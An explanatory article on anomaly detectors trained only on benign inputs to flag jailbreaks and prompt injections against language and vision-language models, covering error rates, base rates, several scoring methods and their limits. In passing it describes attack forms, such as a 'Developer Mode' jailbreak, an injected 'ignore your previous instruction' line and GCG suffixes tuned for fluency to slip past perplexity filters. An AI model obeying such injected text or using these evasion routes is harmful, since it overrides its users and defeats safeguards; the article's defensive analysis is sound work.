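# False Alarms and Base Rates in Anomaly Detectors Trained Only on Benign Inputs

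## What a benign-only detector does and how its errors are counted

A benign-only detector is a program trained only on harmless inputs. It screens the inputs to an AI model and flags those that look unlike its training data. Malware researchers use the same idea, called anomaly detection or one-class classification, to model how ordinary software looks and treat departures from that pattern as suspicious. For language models, the attacks to catch are jailbreaks and prompt injections.

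### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and vision-language models

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model produce output that this training should prevent. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) divides a typical jailbreak into an exploit, which is reusable wording, and a payload, which is the forbidden request. One exploit popular in June 2023 told ChatGPT to behave as if a "Developer Mode" were switched on, and ended in a blank where the user typed the payload. If the user types a question about the weather there instead, the output is harmless, though the exploit's wording is just as strange.

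A prompt injection is an instruction placed in a model's input, often in outside content, to override those of the user or developer. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that summarises documents. The program receives the Declaration of Independence with a line added at the end, telling the model to ignore its previous instruction and print "Injected." The model prints only that word and no summary. Printing it doesn't violate the model's safety training. An injection differs from a jailbreak in this respect, because it targets the application's task. The same attack on an email assistant could send spam in the user's name.

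A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. For example, it can read the hours off a sign in a photograph of a shop door to tell a user when the shop closes. *JailDAM* (Nian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists captioning, visual question answering and search among the everyday uses. Image input also gives attackers more options. They can put a forbidden request inside the image, in a visual form that the model can read but a text filter cannot. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) stress in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* that attackers can also alter the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice.

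### Why train without attacks

The more familiar way to build a detector is to train a classifier on inputs labeled as attacks or harmless. One problem with this is that attacks change. Piet and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023, then trained a detector on the first month of data and did not update it. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. This decline alone is not a reason to give up on attack data, because retraining can reduce it. When the researchers retrained a detector every week on its own predictions, with no new human labels, the share of missed jailbreaks fell from 4% to 0.3%, while the detector flagged only 0.1% of harmless queries. Retraining works while attacks change slowly, but the researchers say it fails when a wholly new kind of attack appears. Their data set also excluded jailbreaks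 generated by algorithms.

Labelled attacks are also scarce. Nian and colleagues argue that practitioners often have no broad collection of jailbreaks and must work from written policies on what counts as harmful. *Enhanced Consistency Bi-directional GAN (CBiGAN) for Malware Anomaly Detection* (2025) makes the same case for malware, where malicious samples may be few, noisy or always changing. Harmless inputs, by contrast, accumulate in any running service, although somebody still has to check that no attacks are mixed in with them.

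The most telling evidence concerns existing attacks that are missing from the training set. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used prompts from 18 data sets to train simple classifiers on a language model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while reading a prompt. When training and test examples came from the same data sets, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.996, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. When Fomin tested on each data set after excluding it entirely from training, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Part of the explanation is that a classifier can learn to recognise the data set instead of the attack, for example by associating one layout with malicious text and the layout of company email with safe text. A separate classifier correctly identified which data set a prompt came from 96.6% of the time.

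*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) found a much wider gap among detectors that practitioners can download. PIGuard, a prompt-injection classifier, caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a benchmark of doctored emails, tables and code answers, with its threshold set to flag 1% of the benchmark's harmless inputs. At the same false-alarm rate, it caught 2.1% of the injections in AgentDojo, where the attacks are hidden in the output of an AI agent's tools, such as calendar entries and bank records. PIGuard's training data had included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs.

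Training on attacks is not necessarily a mistake. The best detector on AgentDojo in Liu's comparison, from Horizon-Labs, had also trained on attacks. Liu found no overlap between its training data and any of the benchmarks, yet it caught 82.2% of AgentDojo's injections and every injection on a second agent benchmark, though only 37.7% on BIPIA. Its training data had included inputs formatted like an agent's tool outputs. Detectors seem to work on the forms of input they were trained on, for harmless inputs as much as for attacks. PIGuard, for example, gave its highest possible score, 1.00, to a harmless tool message reading "Password updated." A defender who trains only on harmless data no longer depends on a stale collection of attacks, but depends even more on the collection of harmless inputs.

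### From input to alarm

A benign-only detector first represents the input as a list of numbers. These may come from a separate encoder, as in JailDAM, which uses the image-and-text encoder CLIP, or from the activations of the protected model. The detector then computes an anomaly score, which rises as the input looks less like the benign training data. It flags the input *x* when *s(φ(x))* > *τ*, where *φ(x)* is the representation, *s* is the scoring function and *τ* is the threshold. The last step is to act on the flag.

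Learning to Detect, by Liang and colleagues, applies the steps to a vision-language model. For each layer of the model, a small classifier estimates the probability that the input is unsafe, and the list of these probabilities is the representation. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it, is trained on the lists from 320 safe inputs. It rebuilds a new list well only if it resembles those, so the rebuilding error serves as the score. The detector flags an input as an attack when the error is above the threshold.

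A detector is benign-only in the strict sense if both its model of normality and its score come from harmless inputs alone. In this system, the autoencoder meets that definition but the layer classifiers do not, because they were trained on pairs of safe and openly unsafe requests, though never on jailbreaks. JailDAM trains only on safe inputs, but its features measure how close an input is to a list of harmful concepts that GPT-4o generated from written policies. Detectors described as using "no attack data" can therefore use quite different amounts of information about harm.

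What happens after a flag depends on the setting. In the setup Jacob and colleagues describe, the detector passes unflagged queries to the model unchanged and blocks flagged ones, in which case the user sees a refusal. An agent may instead discard the flagged tool output, or stop and ask a person. The detector's location also affects the range of inputs it must learn as normal. That range is narrow inside a single application, but much larger and looser at a model provider, which handles everything from chat to structured application data.

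### What a high score can mean

A high score says that an input is unlike the training data, and inputs can be unlike the training data for quite different reasons.

Some attack inputs are adversarially perturbed, meaning that an attacker has used the model's gradients, which show how its output responds to small changes in the input, to compute an alteration that makes the output go wrong. Liang and colleagues test one such attack, in which a single altered image gets the model to answer many unsafe questions. They distinguish it from prompt manipulation, where the attacker rewrites the text or composes the image, usually without using gradients.

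Other inputs are out-of-distribution (OOD) but harmless. OOD means drawn from a different distribution than the training data, regardless of intent. If a detector is trained on questions about everyday photographs, its training data may not include medical scans. A radiologist's question about a scan would then be unusual but legitimate.

Some inputs are harmful, meaning they ask for something the model should not supply. This category partly overlaps with the other two. A perturbed image paired with a dangerous question is both perturbed and harmful, while a dangerous question in plain, grammatical English may look statistically ordinary and score below the threshold. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also describes "pseudo-malicious" prompts, which are harmless in intent but full of alarming words,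 such as a question about baking a bomb-shaped cake. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues want a detector to accept these as well as ordinary prompts, and to flag both plain harmful requests and jailbreaks. The anomaly score can reflect that distinction only if it leaves traces in the representation.

### Counting the errors

Once each test input is labeled benign or attack, the detector's verdicts fall into four cells. The table below uses rates that *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) reports for JailDAM on a mixed benchmark with equal numbers of benign inputs and attacks, scaled to 1,000 of each.

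| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 706 | 294 | 1,000 |
| Benign inputs | 271 | 729 | 1,000 |
| All inputs | 977 | 1,023 | 2,000 |

The true-positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 706 of 1,000 (70.6%). The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that it flags, here 271 of 1,000 (27.1%). Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are attacks, here 706 of 977 (about 72%). The base rate is the share of all inputs that are attacks, here 1,000 of 2,000 (50%).

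TPR and FPR each use a single row of the table, so adding more benign inputs of the same kind doesn't change them. Precision uses both rows, so it falls as added benign inputs produce more false alarms. In real traffic, benign inputs usually far outnumber attacks. The 50% base rate comes from how researchers build tests. Liang and colleagues used 400 safe and 400 unsafe inputs, and Zhang and colleagues also used equal numbers of each.

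All of these figures except the base rate depend on the threshold, but AUROC does not. It is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random benign input, with ties counted as half. (The name refers to the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves.) The table gives only a range for AUROC. There are a million ways to pair one attack with one benign input. In 706 × 729 = 514,674 of them, the detector flagged the attack and passed the benign input, so the attack scored higher. In 294 × 271 = 79,674 pairs, it missed the attack and flagged the benign input, so the benign input scored higher. In the remaining 405,652, both inputs fell on the same side of the threshold, and the table doesn't show which scored higher. The AUROC is therefore between about 51% and 92%; the reported value is 78.9%.

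AUROC averages over every threshold, including those nobody would use. Jacob and colleagues compared two earlier prompt-injection detectors and found an AUROC of 0.874 for PromptGuard and 0.765 for InjecGuard. But with thresholds set for an FPR of 1%, InjecGuard caught 20.4% of attacks and PromptGuard only 12.8%. TPR at a low, fixed FPR is therefore more informative than AUROC for a filter that must rarely block ordinary users.

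An FPR depends on what the tester counts as one input, so even a low FPR needs checking. Liu replayed 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks, which produced 339 tool outputs. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the outputs. But a task fails if any of its outputs is flagged, so PIGuard would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks.

Papers also differ in which inputs they label benign. Jacob and colleagues look only for injections, so they label a toxic request with no injection benign and count flagging it as an error, while Zhang and colleagues count flagging a harmful request as a success. The choice of harmless test inputs matters at least as much. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) describes a detector with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) above 0.98 on held-out data from its own training distribution. The same detector blocked about one in three harmless inputs that touched on security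 topics and came from an outside source.

Unlike that detector, which learned from attack examples, one trained only on harmless inputs can flag an input only for being unfamiliar. Its usefulness depends on whether unusual inputs are harmful and on how many of its alarms are false when attacks are rare.

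## Fitting an anomaly score to benign inputs

The first step in building a benign-only detector is choosing which numbers will represent each input. This choice matters at least as much as the formula for the anomaly score, because any formula gives two inputs the same score if they are represented by the same numbers.

### Pixels, embeddings or hidden states

The simplest representation is the input itself, but raw pixels are a poor basis for measuring distance. A colour image of 336 by 336 pixels is a list of 338,688 numbers, and most of them change if the camera moves slightly between two photographs of the same shop door. An attacker can alter an image by amounts too small to notice, so the attacked copy can be closer to the original in pixel distance than the harmless second photograph is. Raw text is a sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes.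 Tokens have no natural distance between them, but a language model can assign the sequence a probability, which perplexity filters use.

A separate encoder such as CLIP condenses the input into a shorter list of numbers, called an embedding, and inputs with similar content get similar embeddings. Another encoder, FLAVA, produces 768 numbers for text alone or for text and image together. A developer can compute embeddings without access to the protected model. But an encoder built to match pictures with descriptions may keep the fact that an image shows a street sign and lose the odd wording on it. Perturbing an image to mislead one model may also leave another model's embedding of it almost unchanged.

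Hidden states are the activations inside the protected model. A detector usually takes them at the last token of the input, when the model has processed the whole input and is about to answer. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* compared this position with an average over all tokens and with the last five tokens, and the last token worked best. The middle layers separated benign from malicious prompts better than the early or late ones. The paper ranked the layers using pairs of prompts with almost identical wording, one harmful and one not. A developer who picks a layer this way has used harmful examples, even if every later step uses only benign ones.

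### Mahalanobis distance

To use the Mahalanobis distance, a developer computes the mean *μ* of the benign representations and their covariance matrix *Σ*, which records how much each number varies and how each pair of numbers varies together. The score of a new representation *z* is

*D²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)*

Some papers take the square root, which doesn't change the order of the scores. The inverse covariance *Σ⁻¹* gives more weight to departures in directions where benign inputs vary little, whereas Euclidean distance treats all directions alike.

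Suppose a detector uses only two numbers per prompt, its length and its count of distinct words, both rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Long prompts usually contain more distinct words, so let the covariance between the two be 0.8. Prompt A, at (2, 2), is long and has many distinct words. Prompt B, at (2, −2), is just as long but has very few, perhaps because it repeats one phrase over and over. Both are √8, or about 2.83, from the mean in ordinary distance. For a point (*a*, *b*), the formula becomes

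*D² = (a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36*

This gives 1.6/0.36 ≈ 4.4 for A and 14.4/0.36 = 40 for B. A continues the usual pattern and B breaks it.

Outside language models, *Benchmarking Cyberattack Detection in Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure with Benign User Updates* (2026) uses the same distance to score changes to charging requests. A change counts as more suspicious when demand, rate, timing and duration don't move together as they normally do.

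The score works best when the benign data follow a single Gaussian distribution, the multivariate version of the bell curve. If they do, about 11% of benign prompts in the example would score higher than A and about two in a billion would score higher than B. Real traffic rarely follows a single Gaussian. If half the benign inputs are photographs of receipts and the other half are questions about code, the mean lies between the two groups, and a strange input that also lies between them gets a low score. One remedy is to fit a separate mean to each group and use the smallest distance as the score.

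### Shrinkage when samples are few

The covariance matrix is hard to estimate because it has so many entries, about 8.4 million distinct ones for a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, which is a typical size. A developer with 414 benign inputs, the number that *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection* used in one test, can observe variation in at most 413 directions. The estimated variance in the other 3,683 is zero, so the matrix has no inverse. Even with somewhat more inputs than dimensions, the estimated variance in some directions will be too low by chance. The inverse then gives too much weight to deviations in those directions, and ordinary new inputs get very high scores.

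Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, a standard correction, replaces the sample covariance *S* with a blend:

*Σ̂ = (1 − λ) S + λ (tr(S)/d) I*

Here *d* is the number of dimensions, *tr(S)/d* is the average variance, and *I* is the identity matrix, which represents equal variance in every direction and no correlations. The method estimates *λ*, a weight between 0 and 1, from the benign data. Any *λ* above zero gives every direction some variance, so the inverse exists.

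Shrinkage also removes some of the information that made the distance useful. In the two-number example, *λ* = 0.5 halves the covariance to 0.4, which raises A's score from 4.4 to 5.7 and lowers B's from 40 to 13.3. At *λ* = 1 both scores are 8, the squared ordinary distance.

Another approach is to reduce the number of dimensions before estimating anything. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the training data vary most. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) reduces prompt representations to at most 32 dimensions, so the covariance has at most 528 distinct entries, then fits a mean and a Ledoit–Wolf covariance to each known source of prompts. In its tests, detection levelled off at 32 dimensions. *TrajGuard* (2026) also combines PCA with shrinkage, on hidden states recorded while the model writes its answer, though it fits malicious examples as well as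 benign ones. PCA may miss an attack that departs from normal in one of the discarded directions, where benign inputs hardly vary.

### Mahalanobis scores for unfamiliar and attacked images

Most of these elements appear in earlier work on image classifiers. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee and colleagues (2018) used one score to detect both unfamiliar images and adversarially perturbed ones. They used a trained classifier's features to compute a mean vector for each class and estimate one covariance matrix shared by all classes. An image's score was its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean.

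They argued for the Gaussian assumption indirectly. If each class is a Gaussian cloud and all share one covariance, the class probabilities have the same form as those of a standard neural classifier, so the features of a trained classifier might be Gaussian too. As a check, they classified images by the nearest class mean and got about the same accuracy as the original network. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) counts this as support for the assumption. The support is limited for a detector, because false alarms depend on how often benign images land far from every class, and accuracy at picking the nearest class is little guide to that.

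In one experiment, the network was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects and animals, and the unfamiliar images were house numbers from SVHN. At a threshold that flagged 5% of the CIFAR-10 images, the plain distance flagged 54.5% of the house numbers, while a detector based on the classifier's own confidence flagged 32.5%. Lee and colleagues then combined distances from several layers and adjusted each image slightly towards its nearest class before scoring it. With both changes, the detector flagged 96.4% of the house numbers.

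However, they tuned these additions on 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 unfamiliar ones, including house numbers, so 54.5% is the figure for a strictly benign-only detector. They also tried tuning on perturbed versions of the familiar images, without any unfamiliar ones. This made almost no difference in several pairings of data sets, but for a network trained on CIFAR-100, the share of house numbers flagged fell from 91.9% to 41.9%.

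The results on adversarial images also depended on attack examples. When the detector's layer weights were tuned on the same attack as the test images, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.958 for CW and 0.916 for DeepFool, both strong attacks. When the weights were tuned only on a simpler attack, the figures were 0.939 and 0.781. The score did transfer to attacks it had not been tuned on, but generalising from one attack to others is easier than detecting attacks without any attack examples.

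### Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour

A nearest-neighbour detector stores the benign representations and measures how far a new one is from them:

*s(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖*

where *z₍ₖ₎* is the *k*-th closest stored representation. Developers often rescale every representation to length 1 first, so that only its direction matters. There is no covariance to estimate and no need for a single cloud. The receipts and the code questions can form separate groups, and an input in the gap between them will be far from both.

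The value of *k* determines how many similar training inputs an input needs before it counts as normal. With *k* = 1, a single attack left in the training data by mistake makes every similar attack look normal. A larger *k* protects against such mistakes but gives high scores to legitimate inputs that have few similar examples. Suppose the training data contain only two questions about X-rays and *k* is 3. A third X-ray question has two close neighbours, but its third-nearest neighbour is a picture of something else, so it gets a high score.

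A related problem arises when some benign inputs are more spread out than others. Stock questions in a customer-service log lie close together, while creative writing requests may be far apart. A threshold low enough to catch odd customer-service questions would flag much of the creative writing. High dimensions make this worse because the distances from a point to its near and far neighbours become more similar, so the points identified as its nearest neighbours can change from one small sample to another.

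### One-class SVM and support vector data description

A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around the benign data. It relies on a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The usual one is

*k(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²)*

which equals 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 as they move apart. Fitting the SVM to *n* benign inputs means solving

*minimise ½‖w‖² + (1/(νn)) Σ ξᵢ − ρ, subject to w·Φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0*

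The kernel *k* implies a mapping *Φ* into a new space, where *w* and *ρ* define the boundary and *ξᵢ* is the amount by which training input *i* falls outside it. The solution gives each training input a weight *αᵢ*, and the anomaly score is *s(x) = ρ − Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x)*. An input similar to many heavily weighted training inputs gets a low score, and an input with a score above zero is outside the boundary.

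The developer chooses *ν*, a number between 0 and 1, which limits how many training inputs can fall outside the boundary. The weights must add up to 1, and none can exceed 1/(*νn*). Every training input outside the boundary has this maximum weight, so at most *νn* inputs can be outside. Because of the same limit on each weight, at least *νn* inputs must have a weight above zero for the total to reach 1. These inputs are the support vectors, the only training inputs that the detector has to store. With *n* = 1,000 and *ν* = 0.05, at most 50 inputs are outside the boundary and at least 50 are support vectors.

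Setting *ν* = 0.05 caps the false-positive rate at 5% only on the inputs used in fitting. A flexible boundary can fit those inputs closely and still exclude many new benign ones. The kernel's *γ* controls that flexibility. If *γ* is very large, the boundary closely surrounds each training input, and the detector flags almost anything new as an anomaly. If *γ* is very small, the boundary is smooth and also encloses empty regions where attacks may fall. Held-out benign inputs can reveal a boundary that is too tight, but without attack examples the developer has no direct way to detect one that is too loose.

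Support vector data description (SVDD) looks for the smallest sphere that contains most of the benign data:

*minimise R² + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to ‖Φ(xᵢ) − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0*

The sphere has centre *a* and radius *R*, and *C* sets the penalty for leaving a training input outside it. The score is *‖Φ(x) − a‖² − R²*. With the kernel above and *C* = 1/(*νn*), SVDD and the one-class SVM give the same boundary. Without a kernel, SVDD uses an ordinary sphere, which does not account for correlations. In the two-number example, a sphere centred at the mean would give prompts A and B the same score.

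### Autoencoder reconstruction error

In an autoencoder, an encoder *f* does the compressing and a decoder *g* the rebuilding. The score is the rebuilding error, whose average over the benign inputs training minimises:

*s(z) = ‖z − g(f(z))‖²*

The method assumes that the compressed version has room for the patterns in benign data and little else. If so, the network can learn curved and irregular patterns that a single Gaussian would miss. But the training objective only rewards reconstructing benign inputs well, and doesn't require the network to reconstruct attacks badly.

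An autoencoder can give a low error to an input far from its training data. A linear autoencoder that compresses the two prompt features into one number learns to keep the position along the line where length and distinct words rise together. Prompt A lies on that line, so its error is 0, while B has an error of 8. But a prompt at (20, 20) also has an error of 0, although it is ten times as far from the mean as A and its Mahalanobis score would be about 444. Larger networks can fail in the same way, by learning a rule general enough to reconstruct inputs far outside their training data.

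If the compressed version is too small, the network reconstructs legitimate but complicated inputs poorly. The size of the network therefore has to suit the representation. Liang and colleagues use a small network, with a three-layer encoder and a matching decoder that work on at most one number per layer of the protected model.

### Likelihood and perplexity

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity turns these probabilities into a score for a text of *t* tokens:

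*PPL(x) = exp(−(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))*

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Using perplexity as an anomaly score assumes that attacks are improbable text. That was true of an important family of attacks in 2023, in which an algorithm called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) adds a suffix to a forbidden request and keeps swapping the suffix's tokens until the model complies. The resulting suffixes were mostly gibberish.

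*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) used GPT-2, a small open model, to score 1,407 prompts from this algorithm, 79 jailbreaks written by people, and about 175,000 ordinary prompts. Nearly 90% of the algorithm's prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. The handwritten jailbreaks scored about the same as regular text. Some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, most often short ones containing code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English.

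Short prompts are hard to score because one unlikely token can dominate the average. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137 under GPT-2, and misspelling the last word as "goodd" raises it to 1,045. Alon and Kamfonas got no usable value for replies such as "yes", "ok" and "continue", since a single token has no earlier one to predict it from. Such replies make sense only within a conversation. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) trains a language model on normal computer logs and scores each entry given the entries before it. A chat filter could similarly score each message given the earlier turns.

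Alon and Kamfonas dealt with the false alarms by training a classifier on both perplexity and prompt length, since GCG prompts are long and the harmless prompts with extreme scores were often very short. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 machine-made attacks in its test set, but none of the 23 handwritten jailbreaks. It was also no longer a benign-only detector, because it was trained on labelled attacks.

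*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tests two perplexity filters. One scores the whole prompt, and the other splits it into chunks of 10 tokens and flags the prompt if any chunk scores too high. Chunks help because averaging over the whole prompt can hide an adversarial suffix. Suppose ordinary text has a perplexity of 20 and a 20-token suffix has a perplexity of about 8,000. Adding the suffix to 380 tokens of ordinary text raises the whole prompt's perplexity only to about 27, but a chunk that falls inside the suffix still scores about 8,000.

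Both filters caught at least 99% of the GCG attacks on each of five models. The share of ordinary instructions that they flagged was much less even:

| Model computing the perplexity | Plain filter | Windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.06% | 14.78% |
| Falcon-Instruct | 2.73% | 3.85% |
| Guanaco | 5.71% | 16.15% |
| ChatGLM | 4.35% | 2.48% |
| MPT-Chat | 7.58% | 7.08% |
| Average | 6.29% | 8.87% |

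Jain and colleagues round the losses to one in ten and call that rate untenable for a filter that drops what it flags. Their threshold was the highest perplexity in a set of plainly worded harmful requests, so all of those requests passed. The filters therefore screened for gibberish, whether or not the request was harmful. A threshold set on benign prompts would give different rates. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that perplexities from different language models are not comparable, so a developer cannot reuse one model's threshold for another.

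An attacker who knows about the filter can aim for fluent text. When Jain and colleagues added low perplexity to the algorithm's goals, nearly all its attacks could pass the plain filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one, and optimising harder for fluency made the attacks stop working. Shortening the suffix to 10 tokens raised the share that passed the windowed filter to 32%. They attributed these results to the weak text optimisers then available. Many later methods routinely produce fluent text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that generates unreadable strings and poorly against one that generates readable instructions. It also warns of false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual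 Information* narrows detection from windows to single tokens, but this too depends on the attack containing improbable tokens.

### Which score suits which conditions

Direct comparisons of these scores on the same benign data are rare. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection* provides a small one. It fitted two scores to 414 benign image-and-text inputs from a benchmark called MM-Vet v2, using either the hidden states of LLaVA, an open vision-language model, or FLAVA embeddings. It then tested them on the rest of the benchmark and on three collections of jailbreaks. The AUROC values were:

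| Score | LLaVA hidden states | FLAVA embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, regularised covariance | 0.994 | 0.977 |
| Nearest neighbours, *k* = 3 | 0.964 | 0.887 |

These values are probably too favourable. Only about 100 benign inputs were left for testing, all from MM-Vet v2, the same benchmark as the training data, so a score could do well just by separating MM-Vet v2 inputs from others. The ranking of the scores is more informative than their values.

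Mahalanobis distance with shrinkage has an advantage when data are scarce. It crudely assumes that benign inputs form a single cloud, but it uses every sample in one estimate, whereas a nearest-neighbour score depends on the few samples closest to the new input. An autoencoder can also work with a few hundred inputs if the representation is already short, as in the detector by Liang and colleagues, though that representation came from classifiers trained on unsafe requests. A perplexity filter uses a language model that is already trained, so it needs benign prompts only to set the threshold.

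Nearest neighbours, a kernel boundary or several Gaussians suit varied inputs, since all three can represent separate groups. The developer needs enough examples of each group, and a large total doesn't guarantee that. Ten thousand captioning requests won't help a nearest-neighbour detector with *k* = 50 judge medical scans if only 30 of its training inputs are scans. Perplexity is the weakest choice here, because varied traffic contains code, formulas and less common languages. Speed should rarely decide which method to use. In the same paper's full detectors, which also use attack data, the nearest-neighbour search took 4 milliseconds and the Mahalanobis calculation 8, while LLaVA took 638 to process the input.

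A developer who can reach the protected model only through a paid interface usually has no access to its hidden states. A separate encoder is the obvious substitute, but from the table it appears to weaken detection more than the AUROC values make it seem. The share of attack-and-benign pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.6% to 2.3% with Mahalanobis distance, and from 3.6% to 11.3% with nearest neighbours. Perplexity from a small open model is another option, but only for text.

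## Why an unusual input need not be an attack

The scores in the previous section measure how far an input departs from benign inputs, but a defender wants to know how likely the input is to be an attack. The scores are a poor guide to that likelihood when an input is rare among attacks as well as among benign inputs, or when attacks resemble common benign inputs.

### The likelihood ratio

Let *p(x | benign)* be the probability of input *x* among benign inputs and *p(x | attack)* its probability among attacks. (For continuous representations these are densities, meaning probability per unit of volume.) The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result from 1933, identifies the best possible detector. Among all tests with the same FPR, the highest TPR belongs to the test that flags *x* when the likelihood ratio

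*Λ(x) = p(x | attack) / p(x | benign)*

is above a cutoff. The reason is a matter of budgeting. Flagging *x* adds *p(x | benign)* to the false-positive rate and *p(x | attack)* to the share of attacks caught, so a defender with a fixed allowance of false positives should spend it where each one buys the most attacks.

Suppose a service receives four kinds of input, in these invented proportions:

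| Kind of input | Share of benign inputs | Share of attacks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 80% | 10% | 0.125 |
| Role-play requests | 15% | 80% | 5.3 |
| Medical scans | 4% | 1% | 0.25 |
| Garbled text | 1% | 9% | 9 |

A detector that flags the rarest kinds of benign input first will flag garbled text, then medical scans. At an FPR of 5%, it catches 10% of attacks. A detector that ranks inputs by likelihood ratio also flags garbled text first, but flags role-play requests next. At the same FPR, it flags all the garbled text and a random 4 in 15 of the role-play requests, and catches 30% of attacks.

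Benign data provides only the column of benign shares. A score based on that column alone, such as −log *p(x | benign)*, ranks inputs in the best order only if *Λ* rises whenever *p(x | benign)* falls. Benign data can't confirm that this condition holds, because it also depends on how attacks are distributed.

### The assumption that attacks are spread evenly

The simplest way to make the claim true is to assume that attacks are equally likely everywhere, so that *p(x | attack)* is a constant. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, showed that many density-based detectors make this assumption implicitly. They call an input anomalous when *h(x)* ≤ *ρ*, where *h* is the density of the normal data relative to some reference distribution *μ*. They then prove that finding the anomalous region is the same problem as telling normal data apart from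 samples of *μ*. In a mixture where a share *s* of the inputs is benign and the rest come from *μ*,

*P(benign | x) = s h(x) / (s h(x) + 1 − s)*

This probability is above one half exactly when *h(x)* > (1 − *s*)/*s*. The reference distribution therefore serves as a stand-in for the distribution of attacks, and the threshold *ρ* = (1 − *s*)/*s* for the odds that an input is an attack. If 1% of inputs were attacks, *ρ* would be about 0.01.

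Steinwart and colleagues point out that Gaussian mixtures and nearest-neighbour density estimates implicitly assume that *μ* is uniform. Mahalanobis distance does the same when the benign data follow a single Gaussian, because it then ranks inputs exactly by density. For text of a given length, perplexity corresponds to a reference source that produces every token sequence equally often. Unlike fluent handwritten jailbreaks, GCG suffixes look roughly like the output of such a source, which fits the contrast Alon and Kamfonas found between the two.

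Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on the space. An image chosen uniformly from all possible arrays of pixels looks like television static, and very few attackers send static. A developer can choose a different *μ* without any attack examples, for instance by using a model of general text and scoring each input by the ratio of its probability under that model to its probability under the service's benign traffic. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, defend such ratios as a principled method rather than a mere patch for density scores. But the developer is still guessing where attacks lie. A customer-service detector that used this ratio would give a high score to a request for a sonnet, and might give a low one to garbled text, which is rare in both sources.

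### Attacks inside the benign range

The uniform assumption is stronger than a detector needs. It is enough for attacks to be more spread out than benign inputs around the same centre. If attacks are less spread out, the detector ranks them as less anomalous than benign inputs.

Suppose a detector uses only a prompt's length, rescaled so that benign prompts follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its score is the distance from 0, and a threshold of 1.96 gives an FPR of 5%. Now suppose attacks also follow a Gaussian with mean 0 but have standard deviation *σ*. The AUROC works out to (2/*π*) arctan *σ*:

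| Standard deviation of attacks | AUROC | TPR at an FPR of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.295 | 0.009% |
| 1 | 0.500 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.705 | 32.7% |

The top row might describe attackers who fill in a template of typical length. Their prompts are closer to the average than most benign prompts, so a random attack scores higher than a random benign prompt only 29.5% of the time. A detector that flagged the most average prompts would reach an AUROC of 0.705 on the same data. The benign data and the fitted score are identical in all three rows, so the developer cannot use them to tell which row applies.

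### No score detects every alternative

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no score, even one computed from the exact benign distribution, can distinguish benign inputs from those of every other distribution. If enough different inputs share the same score, there are other distributions whose inputs the detector flags at exactly the false-positive rate, whatever the threshold, so it does no better than guessing on them.

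The proof works by moving probability among inputs with equal scores. Suppose benign inputs are points in a plane that follow a standard Gaussian, and the score is distance from the centre. Each point then moves along its circle around the centre until it reaches the diagonal line, so that (3, 4) moves to about (3.54, 3.54). A plot would show that the points now lie on one line, but their distances from the centre haven't changed, so the scores have the same distribution as before.

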